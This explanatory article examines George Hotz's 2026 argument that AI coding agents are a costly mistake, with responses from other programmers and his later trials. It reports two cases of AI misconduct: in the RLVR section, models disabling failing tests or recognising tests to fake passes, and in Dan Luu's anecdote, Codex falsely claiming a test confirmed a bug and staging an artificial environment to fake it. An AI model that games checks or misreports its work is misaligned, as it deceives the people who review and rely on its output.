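# George Hotz's warning that AI coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes" in software

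## Background: George Hotz and how coding agents work

On 24 May 2026 the American programmer George Hotz published "The Eternal Sloptember", a blog post about coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, read the results and repeat until the task looks finished. He predicted that adopting them would be one of the costliest mistakes in the history of software development. The post drew attention partly because Hotz is a famous hacker who runs an AI company and, according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*, had spent six months trying out models and tools. It also went against the view of several well-known programmers, who had spent the spring saying that agents had finally begun to work. Only days earlier Andrej Karpathy, one of the best-known AI researchers, had joined Anthropic, a company that builds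 them.

Hotz uses "slop" to mean machine-made output that looks finished but is low quality. The title adapts "Eternal September", an old internet joke about 1993, when newcomers began arriving on the Usenet discussion boards faster than the regulars could teach them etiquette.

### George Hotz

Hotz comes from New Jersey and publishes under the name geohot. In August 2007, aged 17, he became the first person known to remove an iPhone's SIM lock, which tied the phone to one carrier. He traded one of his unlocked phones for a Nissan 350Z and three more iPhones.

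In January 2010 Hotz announced that he had gained access to the memory of Sony's PlayStation 3 and to its hypervisor, the layer of software that controls what other programs on the machine may do. Sony responded with an update that stopped owners from installing another operating system. That December the hacking group fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a mistake in the digital signatures the console used to recognise approved software, and on 2 January 2011 Hotz posted the console's private key on his website. Nine days later Sony asked a federal court in California for a restraining order. The two sides settled in April, on the condition that Hotz never again hack a Sony product.

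In *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, geohot (2026) sums up his career as hacking from 2007 to 2014 and AI ever since. In 2015 he founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars. The magazine Consumer Reports ranked its open-source software, openpilot, first among such systems in 2020, ahead of Tesla's Autopilot. He stopped running the company day to day in 2022 and founded another, tiny corp, whose main project is tinygrad.

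Tinygrad is a neural-network library. A neural network runs as a long series of arithmetic operations on large arrays of numbers. A programmer describes those operations in a few lines of code, and the library works out how to run them quickly on a particular chip. Tinygrad does this partly by fusing operations. A simple program might multiply two arrays, write the result to memory, then read it back and add a third array, while the fused version multiplies and adds in one pass. Much of this is compiler work, which means automatically translating the code people write into instructions a processor can run. One wrong translation rule can produce wrong numbers in every network that depends on it.

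Hotz tried agents on tinygrad, so he judged them as an expert in code where small errors do a lot of damage. The other half of his prediction is about what agents would cost large organisations, where he has less experience. He has spent most of the past decade at companies he founded, and he worked at Twitter for less than five weeks in late 2022.

### How a coding agent works

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. A coding agent combines the model with a harness, which is software that sends the model an instruction and a list of tools for tasks such as searching files, changing them or running a command. When the model's output contains a request for one of these tools, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces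 a final report instead of another request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses of this kind.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop tells a coding agent to stop customers from using the same discount code twice on one order. The model requests a search for "discount", and the harness returns the names of four files. The model requests the contents of two of them, then writes an edit that refuses any second discount code on an order. Next, it requests a run of the shop's tests, small programs that each check one behaviour and either pass or fail. One test fails. It places a $100 order with two different codes, worth $10 and $20, and checks that the total is $70. The edited program gives $90 because it refuses the second code, although the shop lets customers combine different codes. The harness returns the failure message to the model as text, and the model writes a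 second edit that refuses a code only if the same code is already on the order. Every test now passes, and the model reports what it changed.

The agent's work then goes through the same process as a colleague's. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that shows every line added or removed. Another programmer reads it, perhaps asks for corrections, and merges it into the shop's software.

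Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) describes a similar, real test of the company's agent, Devin. Devin has to use two particular software libraries to judge the sentiment of a post on X. It must install the libraries from the command line, look up the post in a browser and write a script in an editor. Cognition built the task so that an error would occur along the way, and an agent that cannot use the error message to try again will not finish.

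A change can be wrong even if it passes its tests and a reviewer approves it. Suppose a customer double-clicks the button, and two requests reach the shop at almost the same moment. The order has no code on it yet when the shop checks each request, so both go through. No test covers this case and the reviewer does not think of it, so customers discover the error. Programmers call this an escaped defect, meaning an error that reaches users despite review and testing.

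An agent can also create technical debt, which is future work caused by code that works now but is hard to change. For example, the agent might paste its check into three places, for the website, the phone app and the call centre, instead of writing it once. The code would work, but the next time the shop changed its discount rules, somebody would have to find and change all three copies. Human programmers also produce plenty of technical debt and escaped defects.

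The agent's final report also needs checking, since it is model output like the rest. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Dan Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 which change to a codebase had introduced a certain bug. Codex gave some plainly wrong answers, then a plausible one with a statement that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video and got a convincing one that showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. Luu still went on to use agents more heavily, and has since built a pipeline that turns customers' support tickets into pull requests. Humans review all of the pull requests, with no known false positives so far.

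The model learns to write edits during training, which has two stages that bear on Hotz's argument. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous quantity of text and code, giving a probability at each point to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 0.01 for 99 per cent. The penalty does not depend on whether the code works, so pretraining favours working code only to the extent that it resembles what people wrote.

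Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds the missing check. The model attempts a programming task, an automatic check such as a set of tests scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. This doesn't require a written solution, so a model can learn methods that it did not copy. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) told a conference of Python developers that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 using RLVR to train their models to write better code, especially inside Codex and Claude Code.

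The weak point of RLVR is the check. A model can disable the failing test, or write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. This test tampering may score as well as actually fixing the code. One defence is to score the work with hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works.

### Hotz's views before May 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, having used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15 on a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, with one attempt per problem. Hotz wrote that "o1-preview is the first model that's capable of programming (at all)", which The Decoder quotes as evidence that he was once an LLM optimist and later switched sides. But "(at all)" suggests more limited praise, that earlier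 models could not program and this one barely could.

On 12 September 2025, a year after that release, geohot (2025) wrote in *AI coding*, "The best model of a programming AI is a compiler." Few people would say that a compiler can program. In Hotz's view, the prompt is the real source code, and the person who writes it is still coding, only in a different language. If the result is wrong, changing the prompt and "recompiling" often works better than sending the model a series of corrections.

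He also thought English was a poor language for the job because it is imprecise. It works for common tasks only because they are common; for anything new, the prompt has to be as wordy as the code would have been. English also has no specification. Two versions of a compiler may produce different output from the same program, but both are supposed to follow the programming language's definition, and any failure to do so is a bug. A prompt has no such guarantee, and changing one part of it can alter the whole output.

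The comparison fits best where a model just takes a prompt and returns code. An agent also runs the code against tests, and in the shop example the failing test supplied a rule that the English instruction had left out. But the test included that rule only because a programmer had already written it precisely in code, so Hotz could fairly cite the example as support for his view.

He did not conclude that AI was useless. He wrote that it would replace programmers' jobs in the same way that compilers had, and that spreadsheets had replaced jobs in accounting. He was angry that billions were going into companies that sold vibe coding, which means making software by instructing an AI without reading the code it writes. He would have preferred people to do the hard work of building better languages, compilers and libraries. "What I'm against is hype", he added in an update. He conceded in the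 same update that a more careful and technical style would have brought the post fewer readers, and the blog's footer describes the site as "a home for poorly researched ideas". This doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to expect his forecasts to go further than his evidence. He criticized hype again in March 2026 in *Every minute you aren't running 69 agents, you are falling behind* (geohot, 2026), where he mocked the pressure on programmers to run agents in bulk.

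### The models that the post judged

Hotz's six months of trials began in about November 2025, counting back from 24 May 2026. Willison calls that month an inflection point. The title of best model changed hands five times between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, ending up with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and coding agents went "from often-work to mostly-work". Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, put the change a month later, saying that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In *November Inflection* (2026), a May essay on the website of the software engineer Martin Fowler, a programmer with almost four decades of experience describes how they stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 and have shipped AI-written code ever since.

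Hotz's trials therefore covered much the same period in which agents won these people over, but he came to the opposite view. All of them were reporting impressions. Willison admits that "best" depended mostly on "vibes", and that he got carried away over the winter holidays. One of his projects from those weeks was a version of the JavaScript language written in Python, which he calls "buggy, slow, insecure" and of no use to anyone. He has quietly retired quite a few of the others. That is fairly close to what Hotz means by slop, though Willison still thinks the agents "got really good".

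When "The Eternal Sloptember" appeared, the leading models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 had replaced them. Hotz softened the post in July, and on 30 November he wrote that the newest models were better than him at several kinds of programming. His claims in May about what agents could do therefore describe older models. His forecast about cost does not go out of date in the same way, because the code that agents wrote in the spring of 2026 can stay in use long after those models are gone.

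## What Hotz claimed and how others answered

Hotz makes at least six claims in *The Eternal Sloptember*, a post on his blog, "the singularity is nearer". Some are observations, some explain those observations, and some are forecasts. They need separate tests because evidence against one may not count against the others.

### The six claims

Hotz's bluntest claim is that agents "cannot program". He can't mean that they never produce working code, because he also writes that they make prototypes very quickly. His standard is clearer where he writes that an agent is not close to the bar for a software engineer at any company he has worked at. This is an observation about the models of spring 2026. Agents would refute it if they took ordinary engineering jobs from request to finished change as well as someone those companies would hire.

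Hotz also predicts that models of this kind will never be able to program. He thinks programming requires a world model, an internal model of how a system behaves that lets an agent predict the effects of its actions. He sides, with reservations, with Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two well-known critics of LLMs. A single LLM that could program, trained in much the same way as current ones, would refute his prediction.

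Hotz also reports that agents' output is broken and that its faults are getting harder to find. His explanation is that as a statistical model gets better at imitating code, its mistakes look more like good code. But when reviewers find fewer faults, the agent may be making fewer or the reviewers may be missing more. Suppose an agent's changes in January contain 22 faults, of which reviewers catch 20 and users run into 2. In June the reviewers catch only 5. If users then run into 17, the agent is making as many mistakes as before and they have become harder to see, but if users still run into only 2, the agent has improved a lot.

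Distinguishing these two cases requires the number of escaped defects, which Hotz does not give. His claim could be true even in the better case. Reviewers there missed 2 of 22 faults in January (9 per cent) and 2 of 7 in June (29 per cent), so the remaining faults are harder to find, but users are no worse off. It would count against his claim if, over months of use, agent-written code led to no more escaped defects than comparable human code.

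Hotz reports from his own trials that an agent makes nearly all its progress at the start, then leaves the user asking repeatedly for the finishing touches. "It never quite gets there," he writes. This is a loose observation, because he "suspected" each time that he could have done the job better and faster by hand but doesn't report doing any job both ways. A fair test would time similar jobs with and without an agent, from the first instruction to the finished code. If the agent were usually still ahead after the finishing touches, Hotz would be wrong.

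Hotz's claim about appearances is stronger. Readers used to take correct grammar and tidy syntax as signs of care, but Hotz calls these signs "useless" now. He thinks this is because people assume without thinking that something like a human mind made what they see. Evidence that tidier agent-written code still has fewer faults would count against him.

Bug reports illustrate his point. On the day of Hotz's post, Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Armin Ronacher on reports that people had passed through an AI before filing. These reports had the parts of a careful one, such as a suspected cause, steps to reproduce the bug and a plan for fixing it, but their conclusions were wrong more often than not. Ronacher now wants only what the human saw: the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error.

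Hotz expects agents to hurt large organisations more than small ones or strong individuals. He says the best programmers he knows notice their own mistakes and still carefully read every line an agent writes, except in a few confined areas. In a large company, he argues, feedback is slower and the weakest programmers don't check themselves this way, yet they are the ones "producing 10x output with the agents".

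For example, suppose ten programmers each make 10 changes a month. Eight are strong programmers, and 1 in 10 of their changes is bad. Two are weak, and half of their changes are bad. The table shows what happens if agents multiply people's output without changing anyone's error rate.

| Whose output grows | Changes a month | Bad changes | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 100 | 18 | 18% |
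| The weak two's, tenfold | 280 | 108 | 39% |
| Everyone's, tenfold | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| The strong eight's, twentyfold, and the weak two's, tenfold | 1,800 | 260 | 14% |

If only the weak programmers speed up, as Hotz assumes, the share of bad changes more than doubles even though nobody has become worse at the job. If the strong programmers gain most, average quality improves, but the number of bad changes still rises from 18 to 260, and somebody has to find them. Hotz offers no data on who speeds up in large companies. Records showing that the weakest programmers there gained little, or that reviewers stopped their bad changes, would count against his argument.

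Hotz also predicts, in his opening sentence, that adopting agents will be one of the most costly mistakes in the field's history. He doesn't estimate the cost or list other mistakes for comparison, and the closest he comes to a dated test is asking whether macOS will get better or worse over two years. He would be wrong if companies that adopted agents heavily came out ahead after paying for repairs, outages and rewrites.

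Even if agents cannot program, it does not follow that they will be one of the most costly mistakes in software. A good tool that people trust slightly too far can cost more than one that everyone can see is useless. Hotz's forecast depends much more on hidden faults and on what happens inside large companies, which is where he has the least evidence.

### Two objections to Hotz

Hotz still finds AI useful, but writes that it matters to know when to use it. He calls it a better Google for most searches and "absurdly fast" for a quick prototype that needs no polish. He also grants that models solve mathematical problems he could not solve even if he spent his life on them.

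Hotz himself raises the objection that he was protecting his status. He defines part of his self-worth by his programming, and for a while he believed he was in denial. He gives several reasons for changing his mind. AFL, an older tool that looks for bugs by feeding a program altered inputs until it crashes, had found more bugs than LLMs without hurting anyone's pride. Chess and Go are more popular than ever, although computers play them better than people. He would love to have "armies of robot associates" to clean up his code. He suspects that talk of status anxiety is partly a way to sell agents, since fear of loss is one of the few things that move big companies.

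The comparisons are weak, because few programmers built their careers on typing random inputs and most chess players do not play for a salary. The AFL remark was also going out of date. *Using AI to write better code more slowly* (Lawson, 2026), published the same month, reported that agents find so many bugs in a codebase that its owners hardly know what to do with them, although it made no comparison with AFL. Better evidence in Hotz's favour came six months later, when *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026) conceded that newer models had overtaken him. That concession, made in the title itself, suggests he was not guarding his reputation as a programmer, though his motives have no bearing on whether the code is good.

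The other objection is that Hotz was using the tools wrongly. The text of 24 May does not mention it, and he seems to have addressed it explicitly only in a later addition. But he had already compared the polishing stage to a slot machine, where the user pulls a lever and hopes. Skill has no effect on a slot machine's odds, so if agents worked the same way, the objection would fail.

However, a tool that depends on chance can still be useful. Suppose each attempt at the polish has a one-in-five chance of success and takes 10 minutes to run and check. The user needs five attempts on average, or 50 minutes, for a job that takes two hours by hand. If each attempt takes 40 minutes instead, the average rises to 200 minutes, and writing the code by hand would have been faster. A skilled user can improve both numbers by choosing suitable tasks, which raises the chance of success, and by using good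 tests, which shortens the checking.

Hotz partly admits this when he writes that his friends needed time to learn when to trust agents and how to use them. In March, Mario Zechner, an Austrian programmer, also compared tools that hook people to slot machines. But his *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Zechner, 2026) goes on to describe jobs that suit an agent. In these jobs, the agent doesn't need to understand the whole system and has some way to check its own work, nobody's life or revenue depends on the result, and a person still makes the final check. So the slot-machine comparison is a poor answer to the objection in general.

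The slot machine comparison works better for jobs where the odds of success are close to zero no matter who prompts the model. Karpathy found one such job while working on microGPT, a program that trains and runs a small language model in a single file. He kept asking a model to simplify the code further, but it couldn't, and he compared the experience to pulling teeth.

Hotz could also have pointed to how he worked with agents. WordSpike's *George Hotz* (2026), an automatic summary of a programming session he streamed on 5 February, describes him steering Claude through three pull requests at once, reading its code and rejecting duplicated parts. He said he had used agents badly the day before because they need constant supervision. He did not accept Claude's output uncritically, though he may still have missed better methods.

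### Marcus and the AI bubble

Gary Marcus replied to Hotz directly. The press and commentators have compared Hotz's views with those of other people, most of whom had stated theirs before his post came out.

On X, Marcus (2026) called the post a sign of a "mood shift" that would eventually affect the global economy. Huxiu's *两个硅谷天才吵起来了* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute, paraphrases him as saying that coding is the main pillar of the generative AI business. By this account, Marcus argued that if even an enthusiast like Hotz now thinks the code is slop that will drag large companies down, the whole movement rests on a lie, and the bubble will burst once people realize it.

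Marcus overstates how much Hotz's view changed in May, since Hotz was already sceptical in September 2025. The argument from code quality to share prices also needs evidence about customers, who may pay for imperfect code if it saves them enough work.

Hotz's own argument against the valuations is quite different from Marcus's. In July, Hotz wrote that AI may well create as much value as investors hope, but that the leading labs "won't capture it". On that view, agents could be excellent and the labs' shares still overpriced, whereas Marcus's argument depends on the agents being bad. When Hotz changed his mind about the models in November, Marcus lost his strongest support, but Hotz's own argument was unaffected.

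### Karpathy's gains and complaints

Andrej Karpathy moved in the opposite direction. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work", although Fortune (2025) also quoted him calling the models "amazing". In November he wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, but by December the proportions had reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, which reports on a post he wrote in January.

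If Karpathy had used a better model than Hotz, that could explain why they disagreed. In its article on Hotz, The Decoder attributes Karpathy's change of mind to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which it says shipped in December. This appears to be a mistake. Karpathy's January post credited "Claude and Codex" without version numbers, and in April he spoke only of "the latest models". Willison ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first at the end of November, which fits the December date better. Hotz's trials ran from then until May, so he had the models that changed Karpathy's mind and newer ones.

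The difference between the two men's tasks probably explains more. Huxiu describes the job that impressed Karpathy, a small dashboard for analysing video from his home security cameras. The agent finished it by itself in about half an hour, looking up solutions and correcting its own errors. A few months earlier, the job would have taken him a weekend. A dashboard for one household is very close to the quick prototype that Hotz had already conceded to agents.

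Karpathy made a larger claim in a talk to company founders in April, three weeks before he joined Anthropic. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he predicts that people who are very good with agents will gain far more than a tenfold speedup, but he offers no measurement. In January he had said that the main effect on his own work was less a speedup than the ability to take on projects he would otherwise have skipped. If he is right that the most skilled gain the most, average quality need not fall as Hotz expects.

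His complaints about AI-written code are similar to Hotz's. In January he wrote that models build on wrong assumptions without checking them, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He predicted a "slopacolypse" of code that is almost right. In April he said that reading the code sometimes gave him "a heart attack" because it was bloated, repetitive and brittle, even though it worked.

In one of his examples, an agent made a serious mistake that looked reasonable. His app MenuGen let users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, a payment service. The agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could pay for credits and not receive them. A test that used the same address for both would still pass.

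Karpathy and Hotz part company over the cause. Hotz asks why models that are so good at mathematics can't program, and in May he blamed the kind of model. Karpathy looks to the training. His talk's summary, which an AI model drafted and he then read through, includes a rough formula:

capability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the terms are multiplied, the product stays low if any one of them is near zero. Labs can easily score whether code passes a test, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. Karpathy suspects that they have no good way to score whether code is simple and clean, so training does little to improve those qualities. He sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this and thinks the labs just haven't done the work yet. Hotz now largely agrees. In November he called his earlier argument that middling data must produce a middling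 model "dumb", and wrote that the labs "will eventually fix the RL environments", meaning the practice tasks and checks used in reinforcement learning.

### Who fixes the bugs?

An OpenAI developer who writes as "roon" agrees with Hotz about hidden errors but is fairly relaxed about them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy"*, roon expects many programmers to admit before long that they no longer fully understand the code they submit. Roon predicts that failures will follow, some bad enough to take down whole systems, and that they will be harder to debug than usual. But roon also expects that people will eventually fix them, and that developers will soon stop reviewing code by hand.

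The phrase "in the end" leaves out the losses that come before a bug is fixed. A shop that can't take orders for two days loses two days of sales, even if somebody then finds the bug. Not everyone at OpenAI talks this way, either. Rohan Varma, who leads the team behind Codex, told the Wall Street Journal that engineers can use Codex to check AI-written code, but that humans remain responsible for reviewing code for critical systems at OpenAI.

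Varma was answering a warning from Zechner and Ronacher, which *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming* (Mims, 2026) reported two days before Hotz's post. The pair built Pi, the harness inside the popular agent OpenClaw, and they don't reject AI; both use it for drudge work. "Vibe slop" is their name for software that people produce by prompting an AI when they should be designing and testing. They expect it to lead to outages, security holes and mounting technical debt.

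Zechner had described in March how agents make a mess of a codebase. People make mistakes too, but a person can write only so much code in a day, and somebody usually cleans up the mess when it becomes painful enough. A group of agents can add 20,000 lines in a few hours, with no such pain to prompt a cleanup. Each agent sees only part of the codebase, so it duplicates code that another has already written. Two people using agents can make a codebase as complex in weeks as a large company would in years.

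Zechner also explains why roon's repairs may not be so easy. Before an agent can fix something, it has to find all the code involved, and he argues that it finds a smaller share as the codebase grows. Suppose agents have pasted the online shop's discount check into ten places. If a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it has about a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten, so most repairs would leave at least one old copy behind.

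Zechner admits that his evidence is anecdotal. His main example in the Journal was Claude Code, which he called one of the most broken programs he had ever used, citing its flickering display and heavy memory use. He blames its makers' reliance on AI, but he also makes a rival tool. Catherine Wu, who runs the product at Anthropic, replied that the flicker came from a team moving fast and is now largely gone. She added that the median user had gone from 20 minutes a day to 20 hours a week within a year. People evidently find the program worth using despite the flicker, which counts against the expectation that poor quality will outweigh the gains.

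Hotz thinks small organisations will cope better than large ones, but Zechner expects many startups that depend on vibe coding to fail, because their programs soon become as unwieldy as a big company's. Timothy B. Lee, a computer scientist who writes a newsletter on AI, told Mims about a risk for big companies in particular. Their staff have unwritten knowledge of the in-house software, which an agent can't learn from its training data.

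Zechner proposes writing the overall design by hand and limiting each day's AI-written code to what a person can review. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026), in *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, recommend clear boundaries between parts of a program, automatic checks, and human review focused where speed creates the most risk. Hotz's friends were already following a stricter practice by reading their agents' code line by line.

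## Hotz's own trials, from May to November 2026

Hotz's evidence in May was his own experience of using agents. In medicine this would be a case report, a doctor's account of one patient. A doctor can use a case report to prove that something happens and suggest why, but not to work out how often it happens or how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

Hotz based the May post on two projects, an emulator for AMD graphics chips and replacement firmware for a USB chip. In both, the code has to match the behaviour of hardware exactly, so nearly correct code may be useless. The projects were hard tests and not typical of most programmers' daily work.

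### The AMD emulator

The emulator is a Python file called emu.py in tinygrad's test code. Tinygrad turns neural networks into kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The emulator reads a kernel's instructions one at a time and computes, on an ordinary processor, what the GPU would do with each. This lets programmers test tinygrad's AMD code on a machine without an AMD GPU.

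Tinygrad had used an emulator for this before. In *remu*, Qazalin describes a "minimal" emulator for RDNA3, a generation of AMD GPUs, built for tinygrad's kernels and tested against them. It leaves out some RDNA3 instructions, which is sensible because a simple kernel needs only a few common ones, and the rare ones can be added when a kernel needs them.

Much of the remaining difficulty is in details such as rounding. GPUs have an instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds only once, at the end. Suppose a GPU kept three significant digits and computed 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088, so the right answer is 0.0088. An emulator that rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting gets 0.01, which is about 14 per cent too high, yet its code looks just as tidy as a correct version. Because emu.py is part of the tests, a mistake in it can make a correct kernel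 fail or let a faulty one pass.

A programmer can look up the correct behaviour of each instruction in AMD's published manual, and settle any doubt by running the same kernel on a real GPU.

### The USB chip

The ASM2464PD is a bridge chip for external drives that connects a computer's USB4 or Thunderbolt port to PCIe, the connection that fast drives use inside a PC. GPUs also use PCIe, so tinygrad can run a GPU over a USB cable through the same chip. The chip's factory firmware, the software stored on it, is designed for drives, and nobody outside the manufacturer has its source code. The project's goal was to write an open replacement.

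tinygrad's *ASM2464PD Firmware Reimplementation*, the project's README file, explains the method. The original firmware is 98,012 bytes of machine code for an 8051, a processor design from 1980. Contributors study it with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into rough C, and write one C function for each function in the original. A build command then compares the new firmware with the old.

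The repository also contains an 8051 emulator with a mode that runs the original firmware on a PC but uses a real chip's hardware. Whenever the firmware reads from or writes to that hardware, the emulator sends the request to the chip over a serial cable and logs it. The developers used this mode to record what happens when a computer checks that a drive is ready, one of the simplest requests it can make. The computer sends a 31-byte command and receives a 13-byte reply. Before sending the reply, the original firmware switches five bits on one at a time, then off one at a time. The README lists these steps without explaining why the chip needs them.

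Someone who knows how to program still has to watch the chip to learn that it needs five steps here instead of one. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) wrote in July that "reality has lots of finicky details", referring to hardware like this. His examples included a supplier shipping the wrong part and a device that fails at random after 20 minutes.

Two other programmers' case reports suggest that missing documentation is a large part of the trouble. *Agents rebuilt my childhood computer* (pavkam, 2026) describes using agents to write an emulator of the ES-1841, a Soviet clone of the IBM PC. The early code was bad. Pavkam then began checking the agents' output and gathered chip datasheets, an existing emulator's driver for similar machines and the computer's original start-up program. The agents were "excellent at applying a spec", pavkam found, but much worse at working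 out an undocumented Soviet part "from vibes".

antirez, the creator of the Redis database, had an agent write an emulator of the Z80, a well-documented processor from the 1970s, without internet access. He gave it no steering at all. When the job moved on to the ZX Spectrum, a home computer built around the Z80, he had to steer the agent extensively to get tape files loading. On this pattern emu.py should suit an agent fairly well and the USB firmware should suit it badly.

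It is hard to tell how much of the firmware was written by agents. The repository had 218 commits, or saved sets of changes, by April 2026, but tinygrad's README doesn't mention agents. According to the README, the firmware people install comes from a separate directory called "clean", not from the function-by-function copy. The name suggests that somebody started again with tidier code, but the README doesn't say who or why.

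In August 2026 comma.ai began selling chestnut, a dock that runs the firmware and connects a desktop GPU to the company's in-car computer so that openpilot can run larger driving models. Open Source For You's *Comma.ai Open-Sources Firmware for USB4 Dock* describes the firmware as open-source C code for the ASM2464PD, and another Open Source For You article traces the code to tinygrad's GitHub repository. Comma.ai's product page lists the dock at $249 without a GPU or $799 with one, with a one-year warranty against hardware defects.

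Hotz complained in May that with agents "It never quite gets there", but the firmware project was finished. His complaint may still be true of the agents if people finished the work.

### Would Hotz have been faster by hand?

Hotz timed nothing in May, so his suspicion that he would have been faster by hand rests on how the work felt.

The pattern he describes, quick progress followed by endless polishing, also fits a lot of software that people write without AI. Programmers have long joked that the first 90 per cent of the code takes 90 per cent of the time, and the last 10 per cent takes the other 90 per cent. Emulators are especially prone to this because developers first implement the few instructions that most kernels need and add the rare ones later.

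Suppose a job takes an expert 100 hours by hand, 30 to get something working and 70 to finish it. With an agent, the expert has something working in 3 hours but needs 80 more to finish. Finishing now takes up 96 per cent of the expert's time, and 10 hours longer than it would have by hand, but the whole job is done 17 hours sooner. If finishing takes 110 hours instead, the whole job takes 13 hours longer than by hand. The two cases would feel much the same to the expert, and Hotz may have been in either.

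Three weeks before the May post, geohot (2026) wrote in *Punk, or why I don't stream anymore* that when prompting "you feel like you are steering, but are you really?" He meant this as a criticism of AI, but if people can't tell whether they are steering, they, including Hotz, may not be able to tell how long the job would have taken without the agent. He was also suspicious of prompting before he wrote about these projects, which could have made the failures easier to remember than the successes.

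### July: "some boost"

On 12 July Hotz wrote that he might have been "a little harsh" about models not being able to program. He was now "pretty confident" that he was getting better at using them and getting "some boost" from them. He called this a new skill, which partly concedes the point to people who thought he had been using agents badly, although he added that he had been trying them constantly.

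The one success he described was a small convenience, and anyone could see at once whether it had worked. He had set up a Linux computer with a harness called opencode and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that he ran on his own hardware. He told it to install tmux, a program for managing several command-line sessions at once, "with the geohot configuration", and it did.

In the post, Hotz also returns to his comparison of agents with compilers. He cites a remark by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, that agents make programming 10 times more productive and compilers make it 1,000 times more productive. Hotz thinks both figures are extreme. In September 2025 he had used the comparison to argue that the person writing the prompt was still doing the programming. In July he used it to explain why he could accept agents, since nobody thinks less of a compiler for not being a programmer. On that view,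 the size of the productivity gain is what matters, and Hotz didn't measure it. Still, any gain is a change from May, when he thought agents were slowing him down.

"All the vibe coded stuff is still slop," Hotz wrote, and he asked where all the new software was that the productivity gains should have produced. This criticism is narrower than the one he made in May. On this view, a careful user who reads the code can gain from agents, but has to watch them closely and may find it tiring.

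His question about the missing software is a better argument against tenfold gains than against modest ones. If writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, doing that part twice as fast shortens the whole job by only a sixth. A change of that size would be hard to notice in the amount of new software that appears.

### November: three trials

By 30 November, Hotz had changed his mind about much more. In a post that day, he describes one trial with each of the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

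OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model Hotz had seen beat him at what he calls programming "micro". He takes the word from video games, where it means handling individual units well, as opposed to planning the whole campaign. He writes that for a small block of code, Astra often produces a better solution than he would.

He tested this by giving several models the first week's assignment from a course numbered 10-411 and scoring their code with hidden tests. 凤凰网's *越狱iPhone第一人霍兹：AI编程已超过我* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, identifies the course as one on machine learning compilers, which is very close to Hotz's own speciality. Only Astra passed every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as the code from Kimi, Opus or GLM.

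This is the best controlled of his trials, because every model had the same task and tests. However, it compares the models with one another and not with Hotz, who doesn't report doing the assignment himself. It is also a single assignment. If four equally good models each had an even chance of passing every test, there would be a one in four chance that exactly one passed and looked like the clear winner.

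The length of Astra's code may matter more than its score. Bloat was one of Karpathy's main complaints about agents, and a program a third as long has less to review. But short code can be cryptic. Hotz's link for "micro" leads to a leaderboard for code golf, in which programmers try to write the shortest program that works and readability isn't scored.

Hotz says Google's Gemini Neon is the first model that can outperform him at writing GPU kernels. There are usually many ways to write the same kernel. It might process an array in blocks of 16, 32, 64 or 128 rows, with the same four choices for columns and three possible orders for its loops. That makes 48 versions, and a search program can time them all on the GPU and keep the fastest. Hotz had always imagined a powerful search of this kind in tinygrad, and he now thinks it "was just an LLM". A model can suggest versions that nobody put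 on the list, and running them on the GPU still shows whether their output is correct and how long they take.

When Hotz posted, Gemini Neon was still working on a tinygrad pull request that he calls "slopkernels". Slop does less harm in a kernel than almost anywhere else, because a kernel does one fixed calculation and tinygrad can replace it with a faster one without anybody having to understand the old code. Hotz gives no timings for the model's kernels or for his own.

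For the last trial, Hotz had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 direct a group of Opus models in developing the tinygrad-based server that hosts his project freegpt party. The models benchmarked the server repeatedly, and the final version performed better than one Hotz could write, "at least with any sort of time control". Time control is a chess term for the limit on how long each player may think. Hotz leaves open whether he could write a better server with unlimited time, which employers don't give programmers.

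This comes closest to answering his complaint in May, since a server is a whole program that people use. He suspected then that he would be faster by hand, but here he says he would lose a timed contest. His report is about performance, though, and he doesn't say how often he had to step in, what it cost to run the models, how the server handles a crash, or how hard it will be to change its code next year.

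### How far the trials can be compared

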